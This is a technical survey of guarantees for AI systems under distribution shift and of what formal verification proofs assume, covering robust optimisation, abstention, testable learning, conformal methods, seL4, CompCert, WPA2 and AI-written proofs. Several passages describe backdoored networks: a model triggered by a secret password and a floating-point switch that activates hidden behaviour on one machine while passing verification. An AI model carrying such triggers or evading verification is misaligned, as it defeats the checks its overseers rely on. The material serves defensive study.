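| Population of internal states (Parulekar and Liu) | Small trained transformers | Random samples from D, and a formula that fits the resulting states |
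| Layer-by-layer calculation (Wu and colleagues) | Wide untrained networks | A formula for D, here a Gaussian |

All of these methods estimate probabilities under D, but the harmful failures would occur under Q. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing D "wide enough" to give some probability to anything that might occur in deployment. This is demanding under the ratio rule. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password of 20 random letters, and D generates such passwords at random, the right one has a probability of about 5 × 10^−29. An estimate would have to be accurate at that scale to detect the misbehavior.

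The other option is to learn Q from real prompts. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that this would take samples plus some prior assumption about the shape of the distribution, and that the center has spent very little time on it. According to the overview, learning from samples is safe here because training may have shaped a model to fool its examiners, but nothing similar has shaped nature. That seems right for how often people ask for homework help, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks, because the people who write them look for prompts that the developers haven't seen.

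## Guarantees that hold without a known input distribution

The transfer rules require the distance between Q, the deployment distribution, and D, the distribution the theorem assumes, which is usually unknown. Four other methods give guarantees without it. Robust optimisation assumes only that Q belongs to a stated family. An abstaining learner gives no answer on inputs where it might be wrong. A testable learner rejects a whole deployment if a sample of its inputs fails a test. Online methods adjust the system as correct answers arrive. Each method has its own drawbacks, and a system can meet any of these guarantees and still be one that nobody would want.

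### Robustness over a family of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a central distribution, usually that of the training data, and considers every distribution P within a chosen distance ρ of it, called the radius. Training then looks for the system with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in this family:

minimise over θ the maximum of E[loss(θ, x)], for x drawn from P, over all P with distance(P, D) ≤ ρ.

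Here θ stands for the system's adjustable weights. If Q is in the family, the average loss in use is at most this maximum.

Suppose 90% of a classifier's training photographs show daytime and 10% show night. System A is wrong on 1% of the daytime photographs and 30% of the night ones, or 3.9% on average. System B is wrong on 5% and 8%, or 5.3% on average. Ordinary training selects A. If the family includes mixes with up to half night photographs, A's worst average error is 15.5% and B's is 6.5%, so robust training selects B. If the mix never changes, B's error is 1.4 percentage points higher than A's.

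The guarantee depends on Q being in the family, and the training data cannot show that it is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) describes a standard way to choose the radius so that the family contains the data's true distribution, D, with probability at least 1 − β. This covers the error from a limited sample of D, but not a later change from D to Q. *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) suggests choosing the radius by testing candidates on held-out data or according to the trader's appetite for risk. Held-out data have the same limitation if they come from the same source as the training data.

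The centre and the distance measure are assumptions too. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that a wrong central distribution can make the confidence level attached to a radius meaningless. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, is infinite if P gives any probability to an input that has none under the central distribution. A family built with it around a data set therefore contains only reweighted versions of that data set, and excludes any distribution that gives probability to a new prompt, whatever the radius. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, allows new inputs but requires someone to define how far apart two prompts are.

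A large enough radius makes the guarantee true but useless. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a purchasing problem in which a buyer orders an amount between 0 and 1 before knowing the demand, pays 1 per unit and loses 20 for each unit short. At radius 1, the family contains every possible distribution of demand. Ordering 1 unit then guarantees a cost of at most 1, a bound the buyer could have worked out without any data. If demand is always 0.1, the buyer pays 1 when an order costing 0.1 would have been enough.

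Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied distributionally robust optimisation to language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which somebody has marked as better. Later users may have different preferences, so the researchers minimised the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler family of distributions. They proved that the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The theorem covers log-linear models, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The researchers argue that the analysis extends to smooth neural networks.

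Their experiments used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Another model generated the training preferences, and the researchers scored the results on different objectives. The robust versions did better than the standard one. But they were trained with approximations of the worst-case loss, so the results are evidence that the method helps, not a guarantee for those models. *TPO* (2026) defines separate families of changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the preferences. This makes the protected changes more explicit but leaves more of them to choose. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the preference labels can also be systematically wrong, which robustness around them does not correct.

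### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on how far Q may be from D. They assume that one fixed rule gives the right answers in both settings, and that this rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. The learner receives n labelled inputs from D and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

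share of inputs from Q that h answers wrongly ≤ 2ε,

share of inputs from D that h leaves unanswered ≤ ε,

where ε = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The number v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For alarms that go off above a cut-off, v is 1. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.032, so at most 6.3% of the inputs from Q get a wrong answer, whatever Q is. If v is 1,000, the same amount of data gives ε = 0.99, and the guarantee is vacuous.

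The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h on the labelled data. It then searches the class for a rival classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees on many of the deployment inputs, and stops answering wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those it still answers. At that point h gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, because the right rule is in the class and fits the training data, and would otherwise be such a rival.

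Suppose a sensor's training readings run from 1 to 500, all labelled "no alarm", and its deployment readings run from 1 to 1,000. A classifier that never raises the alarm fits the training labels, but so does one that raises it only above 500. The two disagree on half of the deployment readings, so Rejectron gives no answer above 500.

Abstention removes the need for D and Q to be close, but the class must still contain a rule that works in both training and use. Suppose the earlier sensor, with odd readings in training and even readings in use, should raise an alarm at every even reading and at no odd one. The right rule is then not a cut-off. Every cut-off that fits the training data agrees with "never" on all but at most one of the even readings, so Rejectron may answer "no alarm" almost every time and be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class has an error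 of up to 2% in each setting, no learner can guarantee to keep both the wrong answers and the unanswered training inputs below 5%.

The method also needs a batch of deployment inputs before it chooses S. This is inconvenient, but it protects against an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. In an experiment on handwritten letters, the researchers built such an attack by taking one misclassified image per letter and making 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that never sees the deployment inputs in advance, had an error rate of 77% on a mix of these copies and ordinary letters. A simplified version of the researchers' method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and rejected inputs that clearly came from deployment. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors in deployment and abstained on few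 training inputs.

The theorem limits the share of unanswered inputs only under D. Under Q, that share can be as high as ε plus the total variation distance d. If a hospital buys a scanner whose images all differ from the training images, d is 1, and the system could refuse every scan without violating the theorem. Refusals can also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method when the training data leave a group out, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting better data.

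Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier that best fits a data set, which can take too long even for simple classes of classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster abstaining learners for several classes, but these require the training inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to systems that imitate an expert's actions, where abstaining means handing control back to the expert.

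For language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses calibration questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold that limits the error rate among the answers the model gives. The guarantee requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so it does not cover an unknown Q.

### Testing a deployment before trusting it

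Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the deployment as a whole. It receives labelled inputs from D and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either rejects or returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under D, the learner accepts.

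A simple test compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's features, such as the average of x₁² or x₁x₂. The learner rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between the deployment sample and D. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of that degree to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction.

Matching moments are enough if each classifier in the class lies between two polynomials, one always above it and one always below, that are close together on average under D. The squared gap between the polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small on average under Q, and the classifier stays close to both polynomials there too. The test therefore only has to detect the differences between D and Q that matter to the class, since detecting every difference can take an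 infeasible number of samples.

Efficient algorithms exist for several simple classes, including halfspace classifiers, which answer yes if a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) added the first results for neural networks. In the table below, m is the number of features, and the running times leave out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

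| Model class | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Standardised and log-concave, such as a Gaussian | Polynomial in m and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one fits both settings exactly | Gaussian | m^(log 1/ε) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniformly random bits | m^(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniformly random bits | m^(log(s/ε)) |
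| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a condition on how the inputs spread | Polynomial in m and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU unit | The same | Polynomial in m, times 2^(1/ε) |

"Efficient" here describes how the time grows with m when ε is fixed. For an intersection of two halfspaces with 100 features and an error of 10%, the formula gives 100^6,400 steps. The neural network results extend to deeper networks but take much more time, and they also require a limit on the size of the correct outputs in deployment. All of these classes are far simpler than a language model.

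For some classes, testable learning is much harder than ordinary learning. Klivans and colleagues show that any testable learner for convex regions under a Gaussian needs time exponential in m, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √m. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with no assumption about the training distribution, rejecting whole deployments is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. Even halfspaces are then at least as hard to learn as a problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. However, halfspaces can be learned efficiently without that assumption if the developer pays for correct labels on inputs that the learner chooses before deployment.

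Completeness is a weak guarantee because it only requires acceptance when nothing has changed. A learner could reject every deployment that differs at all from training and still satisfy both conditions. Moment tests can be nearly this strict. A standard Gaussian feature has a fourth moment of 3. If one input in 1,000 has a value of 20, the fourth moment rises to about 163, and a test of that moment rejects the whole deployment, including the 99.9% of inputs that have not changed. The filtering method by Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gives testable learners that must accept whenever D and Q are close in total variation.

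When the learner accepts a deployment but no classifier in the class is perfect, the error bound includes λ, the smallest combined error that any classifier in the class achieves on D and Q. Measuring λ again requires labels from Q. For the sensor with odd and even readings, λ is about 1, so the learner can accept, be wrong on every reading and still satisfy the theorem. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proposes a training objective that removes a separate term for the best possible training error from the bound but leaves λ in it. If the same classifier is best in both settings and errs on 5% of inputs in each, λ is 10%, and the bound falls from 15% to 10%, apart from the terms for the shift and for sampling.

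An accepted sample supports the guarantee only while Q stays the same. If Q keeps changing, somebody has to repeat the test or run an alarm that detects shifts.

### Correcting the system as answers arrive

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It scores how badly each possible answer fits the model's prediction and keeps those within a cutoff that most right answers met in past cases. If past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This assumption fails if the distribution of inputs changes between the past and new cases.

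Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the assumption with feedback. In round t, the method gives a set at level α_t, where a lower level means a larger set. It then learns whether the set missed the right answer (err_t = 1) or contained it (err_t = 0), and updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so one miss balances nine hits.

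The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If the level falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss, and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change over T rounds is γ times the sum of (α − err_t), the average error satisfies

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

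With a target of 0.1, a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the right side is (0.9 + 0.01)/100 = 0.0091, so the method misses between 909 and 1,091 times. The argument uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses.

However, the bound also holds for sets that carry no information. Someone who predicts "any answer is possible" in nine rounds of ten and gives an empty set in the tenth misses exactly 10% of the time. The update rule can behave in nearly the same way. With a step size of 10, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, the method gives one ordinary set in every ten rounds, and the other nine sets contain either every answer or none. The bound for 10,000 rounds then improves from 0.0091 to 0.00011, so a tighter bound does not indicate better predictions.

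Gibbs and Candès predicted how much 12 stock prices would fluctuate, using a step size of 0.005. A version with a fixed level clearly failed on four stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed near the 90% coverage target on all 12, measured over two-year periods. This is good evidence that the sets can track real changes, but the theorem guarantees only average coverage over all rounds, so a medical system could meet a 10% error target while missing every patient with a rare disease.

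*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that standard conformal prediction sets contain the right answer too rarely when the subject matter changes, and that a correction for the new domain makes them more reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four data sets and found that changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights undermined the calibration even when the task stayed the same.

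*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) combines abstention with online correction. A language model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". Users rate the answers with a thumbs up or down, and the method adjusts the threshold in response. One rating gives information about many thresholds, because every lower threshold would have let the same answer through. Lee and colleagues prove that, after T questions, the number of wrong answers exceeds the target share of answered questions by at most an amount proportional to √T. This bound holds even if an attacker chooses each question and its right answer using everything that happened before, provided the attacker does so before seeing the method's current choice.

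In tests on GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, the method controlled the error rate among the answers it gave and still answered a reasonable share of the questions. The tests used trivia questions, search questions and dialogues, some with shifting or adversarial inputs. This is the strongest of the language model results here because its theorem covers changing inputs and does not depend on the model's internals.

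A model can still meet the target by always saying "I don't know". The bound is weak for a model that rarely answers. Over 10,000 questions, √T is 100, so even with a constant of 1, a model that answers only 200 of them could get 100 more wrong than the target allows. The theorem also assumes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are correct. If users approve of persuasive but false answers, the method controls how often they are dissatisfied rather than how often the model is wrong.

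### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mainly on what information is available from the deployment. If no deployment data exist yet, only the robust method applies. The abstaining and testable learners need unlabelled inputs, and the online method needs feedback after every round. Online correction is a poor choice where a single failure is unacceptable, because it limits only the average failure rate.

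| Method | Choose it when | What it still assumes | When the guarantee is true but useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | You can describe the plausible changes in advance | Q is in the family | The family is so large that the safest decision ignores the data |
| Abstention | You have a batch of unlabelled inputs, and someone can handle the unanswered ones | One rule in the class works in both settings | The system answers nothing in deployment |
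| Testable learning | You can call off or delay a deployment, and the model class is simple | A known kind of training distribution, and a small λ | The test rejects every changed deployment, or λ is large |
| Adaptive conformal inference | You learn soon after each prediction whether it was right | The feedback is correct | The sets contain everything or nothing, or the misses fall on the cases that matter |

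## Checking what a proof takes for granted

Even a guarantee that covers every possible input can fail in use, because its proof depends on assumptions about the program, the computer and the tools that checked it. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. Researchers have spent years looking for bugs in verified software, and their findings are a good guide to which parts of a trusted base to inspect.

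### The code around the verified part

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi are meant to show that the servers together behave like a single server. The proof for Chapar covers a weaker property, causal consistency, which means roughly that nobody can read a reply without also being able to read the message it answers.

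The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols, which the proofs cover.

Five of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the clients' requests, and the other six involved disk operations or resource limits. Verdi's server was written to expect a whole request from each network read, and it failed when only part of a request arrived. It also passed on the names of stored items without checking them for line breaks, so a client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break and a second command. The server ran both commands, and the extra answer put all later answers out of step, so a request for the first item returned the value of the second. Chapar's algorithm requires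 a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. When a packet was repeated, the server applied an old update again, on top of a newer one.

One specification bug was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program that carried out a request twice could still meet the specification. Two of the tool bugs were worse in principle because they could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

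The buggy components were mostly a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base. But Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware, so the concentration of bugs in the connecting code partly reflects where they looked. All three systems were also research prototypes. The absence of protocol bugs is stronger evidence, because the researchers searched for them specifically and mature unverified systems have many known bugs of this kind. Their test suite, which targets only the unverified parts, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

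### Compilers, hardware and boot code

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source program prescribes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

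"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to compiler developers. The bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, were in parts the proof did not check. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and was not covered by the proof at the time. Another was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so compilation failed instead of producing a wrong program.

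The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version of early 2011 and found no wrong machine code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. This is some of the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs, because outsiders ran the same tests on verified and unverified compilers.

The developers of the seL4 kernel published their assumptions themselves. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that about 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The C proof uncovered 144 defects, compared with 16 that earlier testing and use had revealed. But it took the following as correct:

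- the C compiler
- the kernel's assembly code
- the code that starts the machine
- the management of caches, which hold copies of recently used memory
- the hardware

In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from this list for one family of processors by proving that the compiled kernel matches its C code. The project's published assumptions also cover devices that write directly to memory. Such a network card could overwrite the kernel unless the hardware restricts it or its driver is trustworthy. The project's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover what a program can learn from how long operations take. That omission became more important in 2018, when researchers published the Spectre attacks, which use timing to read secrets from memory on most modern processors.

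With a published list of assumptions like this, a buyer who adds a network card to a device running seL4, for example, knows which one to check.

### A property that leaves out a step

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides.

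In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) found a serious attack on the WPA2 four-way handshake despite its security proof. The device installs the key when it receives the third message and replies with the fourth. If an attacker blocks that reply, the access point sends the third message again and the device reinstalls the same key. Each installation resets the counter that numbers the device's packets.

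The key and the counter together determine a string of bits k, and the device encrypts a packet p by combining the two: c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the bits differ. When the counter repeats, so does k, and then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can therefore calculate the other. The attack was even worse on some Android and Linux devices, whose software had erased the key from memory after the first installation and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

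The attack on the protocol does not reveal the agreed key or let anyone impersonate either side, so both proved properties still hold. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key. A small repair forbids a device from reinstalling a key that it is already using. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) later built a model of WPA2 that includes key installation and the counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

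### Proofs about compiled programs

Until recently, only a few well-funded projects could afford proofs like those for CompCert and seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote the proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of varied inputs to a library and watch for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these entry points, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The work took a few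 weeks. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs with a small program called its kernel.

This worst-case guarantee covers every possible input under 64 MB, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000. It works because "does not crash" has an exact definition that applies to meaningless files as well as ordinary ones.

The proofs and the attempts to write them also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Attackers can often exploit buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

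The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so a library may still have bugs in functions that no entry point calls. It also depends on the model's assumptions that the program runs as a single thread, includes all the library code it needs and has a fixed amount of memory. Where Claude had to repair a bug, a proof can cover only the repaired version, so people who still run the old one have no guarantee. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the property.

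The proofs also cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, while most laptops and servers use x86 and most phones use ARM. Proving properties of machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but only for that machine code. Someone who compiles the same library for a laptop has to trust a compiler again. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

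In *AlphaProof Code*, Google researchers Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved stronger properties for the ARM machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs link such properties of the protocol to the unmodified code, which the WPA2 proof did not do. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. A computer checks the proofs, but people have to judge whether the 26,000 lines are right. That is far less to review than 6.5 million lines, but still far more than the few hundred where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

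Any software that a verified program runs on also belongs to the trusted base. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The program was written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs.

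The property needs just as much attention. A 2026 presentation on Lean (2026) gives this theorem about a version of zlib, here in simplified notation:

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data, if the size of the data is at most the limit.

The theorem guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it loses no data. It does not cover a damaged or malicious file that this compressor did not produce. A compressor that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

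### Whether the model matches the program

Raft is a protocol that lets several servers keep identical records even when some of them crash. Researchers proved the core protocol correct years ago, yet the testing company Antithesis has found bugs in every major implementation it has tested. Antithesis points out that the formal specification covers only the core protocol, while the code in use depends on whatever its programmers assumed. Many implementations change the protocol to make it faster or add features that nobody has verified.

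Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap for etcd's and HashiCorp's implementations. Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote a model of each design, including several of the added features. The researchers then alternated between checking the models exhaustively on small cases, testing the real software, and attempting a proof. Each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, which the researchers fixed before trying again.

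The final proofs establish Raft's main safety properties. For example, servers never elect two leaders for the same term, and no two servers apply different entries at the same position in the record. These results hold for the designs after the fixes and workarounds, and only for the features in the models.

To connect a model to the software, the researchers used trace validation. They recorded what the software did during a test and checked that the model allows that sequence of events. By the end, every test run matched. This is good evidence that the software follows the model, but the software may still depart from it in a situation that no test produced. Safety properties also don't require a system to do anything, so a group of servers that never elects a leader would satisfy them all.

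The researchers accepted this weaker link because Raft runs on many servers at once, and the machine-code proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries model only single-threaded programs. For now, a buyer may have to choose between a proof about the exact program in a simple setting and a proof about a design in a more realistic setting.

### Arithmetic on the deployed hardware

Proofs about neural networks also depend on an assumption about arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs that the deployed network produces. Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but this makes them only theoretically sound.

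The order of operations is the main difficulty. Double precision, a common number format, can represent 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 but nothing in between. A computer that calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right and rounds down gets 0, but it gets 1 if it calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between machines or even between runs. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and a network may add thousands at a time.

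Let f(x) be the lead of the right answer over its closest rival in exact arithmetic. The usual robustness theorem is

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

A deployed network can have several possible outputs for the same input. Let r(x, E) be the set of leads that can occur in environment E, which includes the hardware, the number format and the possible orders of operations. The user needs

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E), for every x in X that the computer can represent.

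The usual theorem does not imply that a proven bound holds for the value computed in deployment. Interval arithmetic, a standard technique in verifiers, helps only in part. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for each result and rounds them outwards. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, this gives a range from 0 to 2, which includes the wrong answer 0 that a machine can return. For 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it gives exactly 1, so a verifier that uses this order will miss the error on a machine that uses the first. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic does bound the deployed value if the orders that give the lowest and highest results are known. Finding those orders can be very hard when the machine's order is random.

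An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. The sum is always 1 in exact arithmetic, where the network behaves well, but it is 0 on the target machine, which activates a hidden part of the network that swaps the answers for most inputs. The attack needs no special input, and testing the network on a different machine may not reveal it. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it only describes the ideal network more accurately.

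The danger comes mainly from weights that a stranger supplies, as with Murray's altered network. A theorem about such a network has to include the environment in which it runs. One option is to fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and verify that exact calculation. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practically sound verification because its rounding errors have known limits.

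### A checklist for the trusted base

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that nobody should call software "formally verified" without naming the property. The better phrase is "formally verifying X properties of Y". A bug report describes a single failure that a person can check, but a proof covers all cases, so a mistake in a definition, a model or the proof tool can undermine all of it.

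People used to rely on the researchers' reputation and on years of outside review. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than anyone can review that way. Language models also sometimes write empty specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that the exercise does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

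The label "verified" can mislead even when specialists wrote the proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen published a reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Whoever is right, a buyer needs to know which functions the theorems cover and cannot learn this from the word "verified".

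The Ethereum Foundation sets a better example in its account of proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. It lists what readers still have to trust, including the official RISC-V model, the tools that translate that model into Lean, and the theorem statements with their hypotheses. It also says that the proofs cover only "a number of" SP1's components.

The cases above suggest the following checks.

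| Part of the trusted base | What to check | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Property | List the harms that the theorem would still allow | WPA2's proof left out key installation |
| Model of the program | Find out whether the theorem is about your machine code, the source code or a design, and how anyone compared them | Raft implementations departed from the proved protocol |
| Connecting code | Test it with partial, repeated, lost and malformed messages, and with crashes during recovery | 11 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found |
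| Compiler and runtime | Ask which tools handle the program after the proof, and fuzz the finished program | CompCert's front end; Lean's runtime |
| Hardware and arithmetic | Compare your processor, devices and number format with those in the model | Spectre; networks that behave differently on different machines |
| Proof tools | Check the proof with a second, independent checker, and confirm that it fails when you break the program on purpose | IronFleet's tools could accept incorrect programs |

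The property and the connecting code are the best places to start, because they are usually short enough to read and account for most of the failures here. The proof checker is a smaller worry with Lean, which has several independently written kernels that can check the same proof.

Someone also has to compare each assumption with the system as built. The algorithm behind Chapar assumed a reliable network, but the programmers connected it to an unreliable one.

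## Writing a specification when the environment is only partly known

Engineers can compare an assumption with the real system only after someone has written it down. They cannot completely describe an environment such as city traffic, so they limit the claims in their specifications. They leave some behaviour unspecified, state only the most important properties, set bounds on quantities they can't measure, or restrict where people may use the system.

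### Leaving behaviour open

A benchmark for automatic emergency braking uses several of these techniques. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one neural network estimates the distance from a camera image and another sets the brakes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe one step of such a system by a rule of this form:

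next(s) = { s + (F(s) + B × u(h(s, ξ)) + e) × Δ, for every ξ in Ξ and every e in E }.

The state s is the car's distance and speed, and F(s) is how they change without braking. h(s, ξ) is the camera image in state s under conditions ξ, such as light and weather. The controller u turns the image into a braking command, B converts the command into deceleration, e is a disturbance, and Δ is the length of the step.

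When the environment is only partly known, a specification can list the possible next states without assigning them probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The guarantee then covers the worst case and doesn't depend on how likely each state is.

The rule may also allow things that never happen, such as a pedestrian crossing four lanes in a tenth of a second. Here ξ can change at every step, so the proof has to cover light that switches between noon and dusk 20 times a second. If the proof succeeds anyway, including these impossible cases does no harm.

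The set E puts limits on disturbances. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with the benchmark's full braking of 7.93 m/s² stops in 20² / (2 × 7.93), or about 25 metres. An engineer who doesn't know how much grip a wet road will give can specify a range of decelerations from 4 to 7.93 m/s², and the proof must then allow for a stopping distance of 50 metres. The lower limit is still an assumption, and if ice reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres.

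In the braking benchmark, E contains only zero, so the theorem covers rain's effect on the camera image but not on the brakes.

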